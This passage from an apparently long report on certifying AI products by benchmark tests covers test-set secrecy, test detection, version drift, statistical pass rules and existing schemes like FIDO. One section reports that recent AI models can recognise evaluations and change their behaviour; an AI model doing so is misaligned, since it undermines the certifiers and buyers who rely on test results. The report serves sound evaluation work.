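A certifier can keep one set of cases secret, replace the set regularly, or draw new cases for each product after its developers have finished. Changing the cases more often leaves less to leak but makes the test more expensive.

| Test | Comparability | Money | Trust in the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Every product gets the same cases | One labelled set serves many audits | Outsiders cannot check the cases or the answers |
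| Rotating | Sets may differ in difficulty | Each replacement needs new labels | The owner can publish old sets for checking |
| Fresh | Every product gets different cases | Each audit needs new labels | The owner can publish the cases after the audit |

#### Hidden tests

A test is hard to keep secret when the product runs on the provider's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with GSM1k. They believed providers do not usually train on such data, but they held back some finished problems in case they were wrong. If the router can run on the retailer's own computers without an internet connection, the test e-mails stay on those computers.

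*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, keeps its test set private and publishes only examples, which makes its results harder to reproduce. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, also uses hidden prompts. Outsiders have to trust that the owner of a hidden test wrote good questions, marked the answers correctly and treated all providers alike.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. They simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. GPT-4o and Claude each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models on 805 questions. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers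 60.9 percent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49.3 percent of the time.

So a test owner's staff could favour a client's product without anyone cheating. However, the experiment used two AI models in place of people, and Bansal and Maini do not see the effect in the real rankings of Scale AI, their main example and the company behind GSM1k. Taste also matters less for a router, where the answer is the name of a department. Still, a certifier should not sell training data to the companies it assesses, and it should disclose who pays it.

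#### Rotating tests

When a product does worse on a new test set, the cause may be the product or the set, and it is hard to tell which. In the case of ImageNet, two sets of correctly labelled images from the same pool gave accuracies 14 points apart.

The retailer has an easier task, because random draws from the same mail differ only by chance. It could draw 10,000 e-mails at once, split them randomly into five sets and use one set per audit. The sets would be comparable, but the last might be years old by the time the retailer used it.

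*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes two benchmarks, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, that instead collect recently released questions and programming problems. This keeps them current, but later questions may be easier or harder. The retailer can check for this by running its old keyword filter on the old and new test sets. The filter is the same, so if its error rate changes by more than chance would explain, the e-mails have become easier or harder.

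#### Fresh tests

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the test cases after training has ended. For example, an e-mail router whose training ended on 1 March cannot have learned from a message that a customer wrote on 3 March.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates new problems automatically. Three leading models had to guess missing parts of test items, chosen so that the rest of the item did not reveal them. The models succeeded much less often on the new problems than on existing benchmarks, which suggests they had not memorised the new ones. Problems can be generated quickly, but a generated complaint may not resemble what an annoyed customer types on a phone.

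Real e-mails need reference answers. If two employees each label the same 2,000 messages at one minute per message, every audit takes about 67 hours of work, not counting the time to settle disagreements.

Testing only on fresh e-mails also conflicts with the requirement that the test cover a full year. The retailer can avoid this by setting aside a random tenth of its mail before it gives the provider anything to train on. The tester then uses those messages and some that arrived after the router was finished. If the router does much worse on the new ones, either the older ones leaked or customers have started writing about different things. The tester has to find out which before anyone issues a certificate.

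The objection to fixed test sets therefore does not rule out certification by benchmark, provided that new cases are drawn each time by a fixed procedure. Nessler and colleagues propose much the same.

### Products that behave differently under test

Secret test cases don't help if the software can detect that a test is under way. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing such software in about 482,000 diesel cars. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running to detect the official emissions test. During the test it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

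The official test had a clear limit, accurate instruments and real cars, but it was easy to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

Test e-mails can be just as easy to spot if they all come from one address, arrive within ten minutes or carry last year's dates. A dishonest provider that runs the router on its own servers could then switch to a larger, more expensive model, or even have its staff sort the messages, and a tester who sees only the outputs would not notice.

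Recent AI models can also recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this problem in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

The best protection is to draw the test from e-mails that the router has already handled in normal service. The retailer uses the router for a month, and the tester then picks 2,000 of that month's messages at random and checks where they went. Nothing marked those messages as a test when they arrived. But errors during the trial affect real customers, so a person should also look for danger reports during that month. A provider that knows about the trial could still run a better model for the whole month, which is one reason to repeat the check later without notice.

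A certifier that has to test a product before anyone uses it can at least make the test look like ordinary use, with varied senders, current dates and a normal number of messages per hour.

### Which product the certificate covers

Sometimes a test is sound but the version tested is not the one on sale. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena. The site's operators later explained, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version the public could download, which performed significantly worse, according to the news site The Decoder.

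LMArena, as the leaderboard was then called, published a policy in May 2025 under which it lists only publicly available models. A company that offers a service based on another company's model must disclose which models it uses and keep the service unchanged while it is listed.

A version number alone doesn't identify a product, because the software around a model can change the result as much as the model can. For the retailer's router or chatbot, a certificate should cover at least these parts:

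| Part | How a change could affect the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining can alter any answer | Exact version and release date |
| Settings | A higher confidence threshold sends more e-mails to staff | All values used in the test |
| System prompt (standing instructions to a language model) | "If in doubt, choose billing" would misroute unclear danger reports | The full text |
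| Connected tools | The chatbot gives wrong deadlines if it loses access to the current terms | Each tool, its version and the data it can reach |
| Filters | A stricter spam filter removes genuine complaints before the router gets them | Versions and rules |

If the router runs on the buyer's computers, the certifier can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software's files. A buyer can then compute the hash of their own copy, and if it differs from the recorded one, the files have changed.

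A provider might still prepare a special copy for the test. Consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest avoid this by buying products anonymously. A certifier can do the same with a plant-identification app by downloading it like any other customer. Buying anonymously is much harder with an e-mail router that the provider installs after weeks of meetings. In that case the certifier should get a customer's permission to test the copy they already use, with their settings.

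Results from one customer don't automatically apply to the others. If 200 retailers use the router and each can write its own system prompt, a certificate based on the standard prompt covers only the retailers that kept that prompt unchanged.

### Silent updates

A router that runs on the provider's servers can change without the retailer noticing. Nessler and colleagues distinguish three cases. A "locked" system stays the same until the provider releases a new version, which needs a new assessment. Some providers update their systems so often that testers cannot examine every version as thoroughly as the first, although any update can make the product worse. Other systems adapt while in use, and no test can establish in advance how they will behave. A benchmark certificate suits locked systems best.

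Testing every update in full takes a lot of staff time when updates are frequent. With weekly updates and 2,000 new e-mails for each test, the retailer's staff would have to label 104,000 e-mails a year. If two employees each spent one minute on every e-mail, the labeling would take nearly 3,500 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

It is much cheaper to run the old and the new version on the same e-mails and count how often they disagree. If d is the share of e-mails that the two versions send to different departments, then

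|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ d

An update can change the error rate only by changing answers. If the old version misroutes 3.5 percent of e-mails and the update changes 1 percent of the answers, the new version misroutes at most 4.5 percent. Calculating this limit requires no new labels, but both figures come from samples and are therefore a little uncertain.

The tester has to repeat the comparison for each group that has its own limit. Danger reports make up only 1 percent of the mail, so an update that changes 1 percent of all answers could misroute every one of them. The tester should always compare an update with the version that passed the full test, because ten updates that each change 1 percent of the answers can together change almost 10 percent.

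This is one way to implement a suggestion by Nessler and colleagues that a certificate might remain valid through a few controlled updates before a new assessment is due. This approach works only if the provider announces its updates and keeps the old version available.

To catch unannounced updates, the retailer can send the same 500 e-mails through the router every week and check whether the answers change. A fixed set is acceptable here because the aim is to detect a change, not to estimate an error rate. Some language models give varying answers even without an update, so the retailer first has to measure the normal variation. It should also keep the e-mails secret, or the provider could keep the answers to them unchanged.

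### When the mail changes

A certificate can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the router misroutes 4 percent of German and 8 percent of English e-mails, so it just meets the limit for each language. With 10 percent of the mail in English, its overall error rate is 4.4 percent. If the shop becomes popular abroad and the English share rises to 40 percent, the overall rate rises to 5.6 percent, above the 5 percent limit. The retailer can calculate on the day of the test that the router will exceed this limit if more than a quarter of the mail is in English.

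Other changes are harder to foresee. If the shop starts selling electric bicycles, customers will describe battery faults that appeared in neither the training data nor the test. Nessler and colleagues consider such mismatches between training data and the data a model receives in use an unsolved problem for certification.

A certificate can respond by naming events that require a new test:

- The provider changes the model, settings, prompt, tools or filters, and the comparison with the tested version doesn't show that the router still meets every limit.
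- The answers to the weekly e-mails change by more than their normal variation.
- English e-mails exceed a quarter of the total.
- The retailer adds a department, a language or a new kind of product.
- Staff find more misrouted e-mails than the limit allows.

An expiry date covers changes nobody noticed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several laws that already combine fixed intervals with such triggers. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year thereafter. Canada's rules for automated decisions by federal institutions call for reviews on a schedule and whenever a system changes. The EU AI Act provides for a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, and for continuous monitoring once the system is on the market.

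Cen and Alur see repeated audits as a strength of black-box testing because an auditor doesn't have to redesign the test when the provider changes the underlying technology, and the test needs fewer resources than a deeper examination. If the retailer replaced its router with a different kind of model, the auditor could keep the same requirement, sampling procedure and scoring rule.

Between full tests, the retailer can most easily monitor how many e-mails the departments forward to one another. That count misses messages that nobody forwards, including a danger report that someone in billing reads and forgets. The retailer should therefore also check a random sample of 200 e-mails every month. That is too few to distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 6, but if the rate jumped to 15 percent, the sample would contain about 30 errors instead of 10. It would contain only about two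 danger reports, so staff should separately search the other departments' mail for words such as "smoke" and "burning".

The certificate must also name who receives these results and who can suspend it. The retailer will usually be the first to know that the router has got worse, while the provider has a strong incentive to keep advertising last year's pass.

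## Deciding pass or fail from a limited sample

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 fresh e-mails at random and the router misroutes 42 of them, or 4.2 percent. That is below the 5 percent limit, but the limit applies to the router's error rate on all the mail, and another 1,000 e-mails might have produced 35 errors or 55. A router with a true error rate of exactly 5 percent makes 42 errors or fewer in about one test in seven. That chance is too high under the usual statistical rule, so 42 errors are too many for a pass.

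### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. They compare this to legal procedure, where one side bears the burden of proof. For the router there are two possible presumptions:

- Presumed compliance: the true error rate is at most 5 percent, and the auditor has to prove otherwise.
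- Presumed non-compliance: the true error rate is above 5 percent, and the provider has to prove otherwise.

The choice of presumption matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the limit is a 5 percent error rate and the router misroutes two of the 20 e-mails in an auditor's test. A router exactly at the limit would make at least two errors in 26 percent of such tests, so an auditor who presumes compliance can't reject the tested router, even though its measured error rate is 10 percent. An auditor who presumes non-compliance couldn't pass it even if it made no errors, because a router at the limit would route all 20 e-mails correctly 36 percent of the time.

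A provider that is presumed compliant gains by handing over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's law on hiring tools, which they say requires "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying the null hypothesis. They add that a test can only reject a null hypothesis, so an auditor who presumes compliance can't obtain a statistically significant confirmation of it, however much data the employer supplies.

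Cen and Alur say the choice of presumption depends on the context, and they mostly work with presumed compliance. That seems right for an authority that wants to fine an employer. But certification should presume non-compliance, because a certifier states that someone has demonstrated conformity, and a lack of proof of non-compliance doesn't demonstrate it.

The presumption also reverses the meaning of "false positive". Cen and Alur use the term for a compliant product that the auditor finds non-compliant, but a certifier would use it for a bad product that passes. The terms "false certification", which harms customers, and "false rejection", which harms the provider, are clearer.

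### The exact upper bound

If a router's true error rate is p and the tester draws n e-mails independently, the number of errors X follows the binomial distribution. The probability of x errors or fewer is

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k e-mails out of n. As p rises, this probability falls, because a worse router is less likely to make so few errors. The tester looks for the value of p at which it equals 0.05. This is the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. At any higher error rate, so few errors would turn up in less than 5 percent of tests, so the tester rules those rates out. The router passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

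Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. Scholz (2007) explains in what sense it is exact: whatever the true rate, the bound is at or above it in at least 95 percent of tests. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x) calculates it. These are the results for 1,000 e-mails:

| Errors | Measured rate | Upper bound | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
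|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 3.8% | 4.95% | 4.3% | Pass |
| 39 | 3.9% | 5.06% | 6.0% | Fail |
| 42 | 4.2% | 5.40% | 13.7% | Fail |

The requirement has to specify a one-sided bound, because many statistical programs report a two-sided 95 percent interval. That interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, and its upper end for 38 errors is about 5.2 percent. An example from NIST, the US standards institute, can be used to check the software. For 4 defective items in 20, the upper end of the two-sided 90 percent interval is 40.1 percent, which is also the one-sided 95 percent upper bound.

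#### What the 95 percent refers to

A router that breaks the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a router that passes has a 95 percent chance of conforming, because the number of wrong certificates also depends on which products providers submit.

Suppose half the routers a certifier tests are good, with a true error rate of 3 percent, and half are bad, with a rate just over 5 percent. The good ones pass 94 percent of the time and the bad ones 4.3 percent, so about 4 percent of the certificates go to bad routers. If nine in ten of the submitted routers are bad, the same test gives 29 percent of its certificates to bad routers. A certifier who attracts careless providers therefore needs a stricter test.

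#### What a fair chance of passing costs

A good product can fail by bad luck. With 1,000 e-mails, a router with a true error rate of 4 percent has only a 41 percent chance of passing, though it meets the requirement comfortably. To give a router with a true rate p a 90 percent chance against a limit L, the tester needs roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(L(1 − L)) + 1.282 × √(p(1 − p))) / (L − p)]²

For a limit of 5 percent, the test needs about 830 e-mails if the true rate is 3 percent, 3,700 if it is 4 percent and 15,600 if it is 4.5 percent. Halving the gap between the true rate and the limit makes the test about four times as large. A provider that knows its router is only slightly better than the limit may find it cheaper to improve the router than to pay for the labelling.

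### How rare an error a test can rule out

The smallest possible test allows no errors at all. A router with a true error rate of p gets n random e-mails right with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For small p this is close to 3/p. The last column assumes, as before, that two employees each spend a minute on every case.

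| Limit | Cases needed, all correct | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 100,000 hours, or 57 years of full-time work |

This calculation is the best argument for black-box tests of products whose errors are tolerable. It is the same for a keyword filter and a model with billions of parameters, and two employees can label 59 e-mails in an hour.

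The smallest test, which permits no errors in 59 e-mails, often fails good products. A router with a true error rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the limit, would fail 45 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a router would need a true error rate below 0.09 percent. The larger test with 38 permitted errors protects customers about as well and is much less likely to fail a good product.

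The method fails for the very low error limits at the other end of the table because it requires too many test cases. To pass, the forager's plant app, with its limit of 1 in 100,000, would have to judge 299,572 photographs of poisonous plants without a mistake. For an app with a limit of one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million cases if the app made no mistakes and about 4.7 million if it made one.

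#### The case of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone certified AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA, considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester would typically wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system at 5 percent and the risk of accepting one ten times worse at 1 percent, the tester needs to see three failures, which takes an average of 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

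They also show how to convert a limit per flight into a limit per input, a step Levy and Perl left out of their braking example. If the software handles ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so the permitted failure rate is about 2.8 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per input.

Butler and Finelli concede that slow systems can be tested faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 16 days. A plant app is a bit like this, since a computer can process millions of photographs in days. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to check whether each output is correct. For photographs, that takes far longer than running the app.

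Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so requiring this rate is not overly cautious.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli using Bayesian statistics, a method for calculating how evidence should change a prior belief. An observer who knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. The observer could start with more confidence, but would need a reason for it. Knowing that the development method succeeded in all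 ten previous projects doesn't help much. Their formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project succeeds after n successes in n projects, which is 11 in 12 here.

These papers concern conventional software, but the calculation doesn't depend on how the software works internally, so it applies to trained models too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate such reliability. Butler and Finelli saw two options, to lower the requirement or to stop measuring whether the product meets it, and they liked neither.

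### Subgroups and several limits

The router must also misroute no more than 8 percent of English e-mails. About a tenth of the mail is in English, so a random sample of 1,000 contains around 100 English messages. If the router misroutes 5 of 100, the measured rate is 5 percent, but the upper bound is 10.2 percent, so the router fails. To pass with 100 messages, it can make at most three errors, and a router with a true error rate of 5 percent has only a 26 percent chance of doing so. If the tester draws 1,000 English messages instead, the limit is 65 errors and the same router passes about 98 percent of the time.

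Danger reports need a larger sample for the same reason. In a sample of 1,000, the router can misroute at most 12 and still meet its 2 percent limit.

A tester who samples danger reports more heavily can't use the simple bound for the overall error rate, because the sample no longer resembles the mail. One safe method is to calculate a 97.5 percent bound for each group and weight the two bounds by each group's share of the mail. If the router mislays 10 of 1,000 danger reports, it may misroute at most 36 of 1,000 other messages, rather than 38, to stay within the overall limit of 5 percent.

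The router has four limits to meet, one for all mail, one for each language and one for danger reports. A router that breaks any one of them still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing overall, because it has to pass the test for that limit. But requiring four passes makes a provider's good router more likely to fail. If it has a 94 percent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it passes all four only 78 percent of the time.

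Customers bear the risk when a provider can advertise whichever tests it passes. Suppose a product is just over the limit on 20 separate properties and has a 5 percent chance of passing each test. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An auditor who presumes compliance and searches 20 groups for discrimination may well make the opposite error and accuse a fair product. Cen and Alur warn that drawing an independent sample for each audit doesn't prevent this. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 percent error rate by the number of tests, which allows 0.25 percent for each of the 20.

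### Trying again after a failure

A provider that fails will usually want another attempt. Several attempts make a lucky pass much more likely, as calculated earlier, and Cen and Alur point out that the problem is even worse when nobody knows in advance how many attempts there will be.

The certifier can solve this by halving the permitted risk with each attempt, from 2.5 percent for the first to 1.25 percent for the second, and so on. The total risk then never exceeds 5 percent. With 1,000 new e-mails for each attempt, the router can make up to 36 errors and still pass the first time, 34 the second and 33 the third. A provider that wants to be able to retry therefore faces a stricter test from the first attempt.

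Extending a test also gives the provider a second attempt. A provider whose router fails with 40 errors may ask for another 500 e-mails "to be sure", but it is unlikely to ask for them if the router passes with 38. The parties can use a two-stage test only if they agree on it before testing begins and set pass marks that take both stages into account.

After a failed test, the provider may retrain the router on the 42 misrouted e-mails and report that it now gets them all right. The old test then provides almost no evidence about the new version. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce new faults, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without a failure. The retrained router therefore needs to be tested on a new sample, and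 the certifier should count that test as the second attempt.

### Decision rules near the limit

Laboratories that measure temperatures or weights have the same difficulty near a limit. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that states whether something conforms needs a decision rule, which describes how it takes measurement uncertainty into account. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explain the options. (ILAC was the international association of accreditation bodies. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* names the organisation that took over its role in January 2026.)

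With simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit, so a router passes if it makes no more than 50 errors in 1,000. With a guard band, the laboratory sets a stricter limit on the measured value than on the true value. The exact bound has this effect, since it requires a measured rate of 3.8 percent or less to show that the true rate is at most 5 percent. ILAC also lists a rule for "uncritical" cases, in which an item fails only if its measured value is clearly over the limit. This rule in effect presumes compliance, and at the 5 percent significance level the router would pass with up to 62 errors.

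The three rules give a router these chances of passing:

| True error rate | Guard band (up to 38 errors) | Simple acceptance (up to 50) | "Uncritical" rule (up to 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 4% | 41% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 4% | 54% | 96% |
| 6% | 0.1% | 10% | 64% |
| 7% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 18% |

For a fixed sample, a stricter rule protects customers better but makes it harder for the provider to pass, and only testing on more e-mails can help both. Simple acceptance may be reasonable for an e-mail sorter if the buyer knows what it means, since a sorter with a 6 percent error rate is only a nuisance and rarely passes, but it is a poor choice for danger reports.

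ILAC wants the parties to agree on the rule before the measurements, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. If they choose the rule afterwards, a provider whose router made 42 errors has an incentive to argue for simple acceptance.

UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the British accreditation body, says that a laboratory can't agree to "ignore uncertainty", as some customers ask, and still issue an accredited statement of conformity. In one example, a thread has to withstand a load of 10 newtons, and the laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons. The laboratory proposes testing at 10.1 newtons, which reduces the risk of false acceptance to 2.3 percent. UKAS does permit simple acceptance if the rule also limits the uncertainty. For the router, the parties could allow up to 50 errors but require a minimum sample,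 such as 1,000 e-mails (20 for each error allowed), so that no router passes after a test on only 20 messages.

#### Results in between

A rule can have more than two outcomes. ILAC describes a scale from pass through conditional pass and conditional fail to fail. Applied to 1,000 e-mails and 5 percent risks, it would look like this:

- 0 to 38 errors: pass
- 39 to 50: conditional pass
- 51 to 62: conditional fail
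- 63 or more: fail

If the router makes between 39 and 62 errors, the tester can prove neither that it meets the limit nor that it breaks it. A laboratory can explain this in its report, but a buyer who sees a certificate on a website won't know what "conditional" means. The certifier should issue a certificate only for a full pass, and should avoid telling the public that a router with 42 errors has broken the limit.

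UKAS gives one example in which a laboratory testing electronic components sets undetermined items aside, and another in which the result is "retest". BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly does not specify what to do after an inconclusive result. For the router, a larger second sample makes sense if the agreed rule already includes it.

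Sometimes nobody needs a pass or fail verdict. UKAS notes that a laboratory can report a measured value with its uncertainty and leave the decision to the customer. A retailer buying a router for its own use may learn more from a result of "4.2 percent, and probably no more than 5.4" than from a "fail".

### What the calculation assumes

#### Independent draws

The binomial formula requires the tester to draw each case independently from the application domain. If the tester picks e-mails at random from the whole year's mail, this holds even though some customers write several times. It fails if the tester picks 200 customers and takes five e-mails from each. A customer who writes in dialect may cause five errors at once, so the 1,000 e-mails contain less information than they appear to. Survey statisticians use this formula:

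effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of e-mails per customer, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same customer's e-mails, from 0 (none) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 e-mails give about as much information as 333 independent ones. With 38 errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 6 percent instead of 4.95 percent, so the router fails.

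Nessler and colleagues accept controlled departures from independence only if a precise mathematical argument justifies them for the product under test. It is usually easier to draw the e-mails independently than to estimate ρ.

#### Answers that vary

The binomial formula still applies to a chatbot whose answers vary, as long as the tester draws 1,000 questions and asks each one once.

Asking 200 questions five times each also produces 1,000 answers, but the answers to one question are as closely related as the e-mails from one customer. The test is worth only 200 cases if the chatbot always gets the same questions wrong (ρ = 1), and the full 1,000 if its errors are pure chance and equally likely on every question (ρ = 0). The tester doesn't know ρ beforehand, so new questions are a better use of the graders' time. Repeating some questions is still useful for finding out whether the chatbot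 gives a wrong return deadline every time or one time in five, because developers would look for different causes in each case.

The parties also have to agree that the first run counts. Rerunning the same 1,000 questions until the chatbot passes by chance is another form of repeated attempts.

#### The same product in the same conditions

Butler and Finelli's formula assumes a constant probability of failure. Sampling the router's e-mails at random from a full year relaxes this assumption, because the sample measures the average over the year. But the average can hide a bad month. A router that misroutes 3 percent of e-mails from February to December and 15 percent in January has a yearly rate of 4 percent if the mail is evenly spread, which understates the risk to customers who write in January.

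The test result also applies only while the product and its environment stay the same. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another, so the retailer's 38 errors can't be used to estimate the error rate at a bank that buys the identical router.

#### Correct reference answers

The upper bound accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong reference answers. If 1 percent of the reference answers are wrong and the router may have repeated those mistakes, the tester has to require an upper bound of at most 4 percent, which allows 29 errors in 1,000 e-mails instead of 38. Rechecking the reference answers may be cheaper.

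## Schemes that already judge AI products by test results

The retailer's router is an invented case, but several organisations already judge real AI products by test results. The FIDO Alliance does this for fingerprint and face recognition, China's standards authorities for generative AI, the consortium MLCommons for chatbots, and New York City for hiring software. The schemes differ in who runs the test, whether there is a pass mark, and what a provider may say afterwards. Only FIDO's scheme ends with a certificate from an independent body.

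### FIDO: fingerprints and faces

FIDO is an industry association that develops ways to log in without a password. It certifies biometric components, which combine a sensor with the software that checks whether a finger or face matches the one the owner registered. A FIDO-accredited laboratory recruits people, registers them and has each log in ten times.

The current rules, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), limit three error rates. The false rejection rate is how often the product locks out its owner, and the false acceptance rate is how often it lets in a stranger who tries their own finger or face. The third rate is how often attacks with fakes, such as a deepfake video of the owner, succeed. Its limit applies separately to each of 14 types of fake.

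| Level | People in the test | False acceptances | False rejections | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

One passage in the requirements contradicts this table by setting the 0.01 percent limit for BioLevels 2 and 2+ instead of 1+ and 2+. This is probably a mistake, because 25 people are too few to demonstrate such a low rate, and a later passage on sample sizes matches the table. Still, a maker and a laboratory could disagree about which limit applies.

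Demonstrating a rate of 0.01 percent takes almost 30,000 error-free cases, which would cost the retailer 1,000 hours of labelling. FIDO gets its cases almost for free. The laboratory stores every login attempt, and a computer then compares it with what everyone else registered. The 245 people form 29,890 pairs, and comparing each person's ten logins with the other 244 registrations gives up to 597,800 comparisons. Nobody has to label them, since the laboratory knows whose finger is whose. (Up to four fingers of one person may count as different "people", but at least 123 real people must take part.)

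These comparisons are far from independent, because one person with faint fingerprints can cause many of the errors. FIDO therefore uses bootstrapping. A computer draws 245 people at random from the 245 in the test, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws from their attempts and comparisons in the same way, then calculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 rounds, the component passes if 80 percent of the calculated rates are below the limit.

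The 80 percent rule is more lenient than the 95 percent bound used for the router. A component exactly at the limit has roughly a 20 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent. FIDO's simulation assumed only five logins per person, and therefore 298,900 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the 80 percent rule allows 23 false acceptances, while a 95 percent rule would allow 17. FIDO expects makers to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck.

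Bootstrapping doesn't help when a component makes no errors, because every redrawn sample also has none. FIDO then bounds the error rate by dividing 1.61 by the number of pairs. A 95 percent bound would use 3 instead of 1.61. For 25 people and 300 pairs, FIDO's formula gives 0.54 percent, well under the 1 percent limit. But the formula treats the pairs as independent, although each person appears in 24 of them, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

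At BioLevels 1 and 2, the maker also has to declare a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000, based on its own tests. The laboratory checks that its results are consistent with this rate, but under the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024) it doesn't analyse the maker's evidence in depth. FIDO can publish the declared rate alongside the certified level, so buyers may see a rate measured by the maker, not the laboratory.

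The people in the test are all adults, with set shares for age, gender and skin tone. At the two "plus" levels, a maker can also choose to have the laboratory check that false rejections stay below 6 percent in each of these groups. The check doesn't cover false acceptances, so a certified face scanner may still mistake one person for another more often within some groups than within others.

#### What a FIDO certificate covers

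A certificate names the product and its version, the type of biometrics, the test environment, the level and the versions of the rules. A maker may call its product certified only within those terms. FIDO runs a related programme for software that compares a selfie with the photo in an identity document, where certificates last three years. In that programme, the FIDO Alliance also publishes measured error rates. Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3, from the company iProov, has a false acceptance rate of 0.021 percent and a false rejection rate of 0.14 percent, and its certificate runs until January 2028. (iProov also provided one of the editors of the requirements.)

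If a software update changes how a certified component matches fingers or faces but the sensor stays the same, FIDO lets the laboratory retest the component on the stored data from the first test, provided the maker never received those data. This makes a retest cheap without giving the maker the test cases, though a maker that retests frequently still learns a little from each result.

The scheme also has weaknesses. The laboratory tests a component that the maker supplies in a special test setup, not a phone bought in a shop, so it has to trust that the product on sale behaves the same way. If FIDO suspends a certificate, it removes the product from its public list without announcing the suspension.

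It is hard to tell whether certified components let in fewer strangers. FIDO requires components in login devices to keep biometric data on the device, which protects the owner but makes errors in daily use hard to count. The scheme does shape the market for the most secure devices. At Level 3 and above of FIDO's separate certification for login devices, any biometric component has to be a certified one.

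### China: question banks for generative AI

China's scheme covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could influence public opinion. It began as a technical document, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China based a national standard on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, rather than mandatory, but officials can use it when providers file or register their services.

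The standard describes three tests of a model's output:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of 31 listed risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in both checks |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

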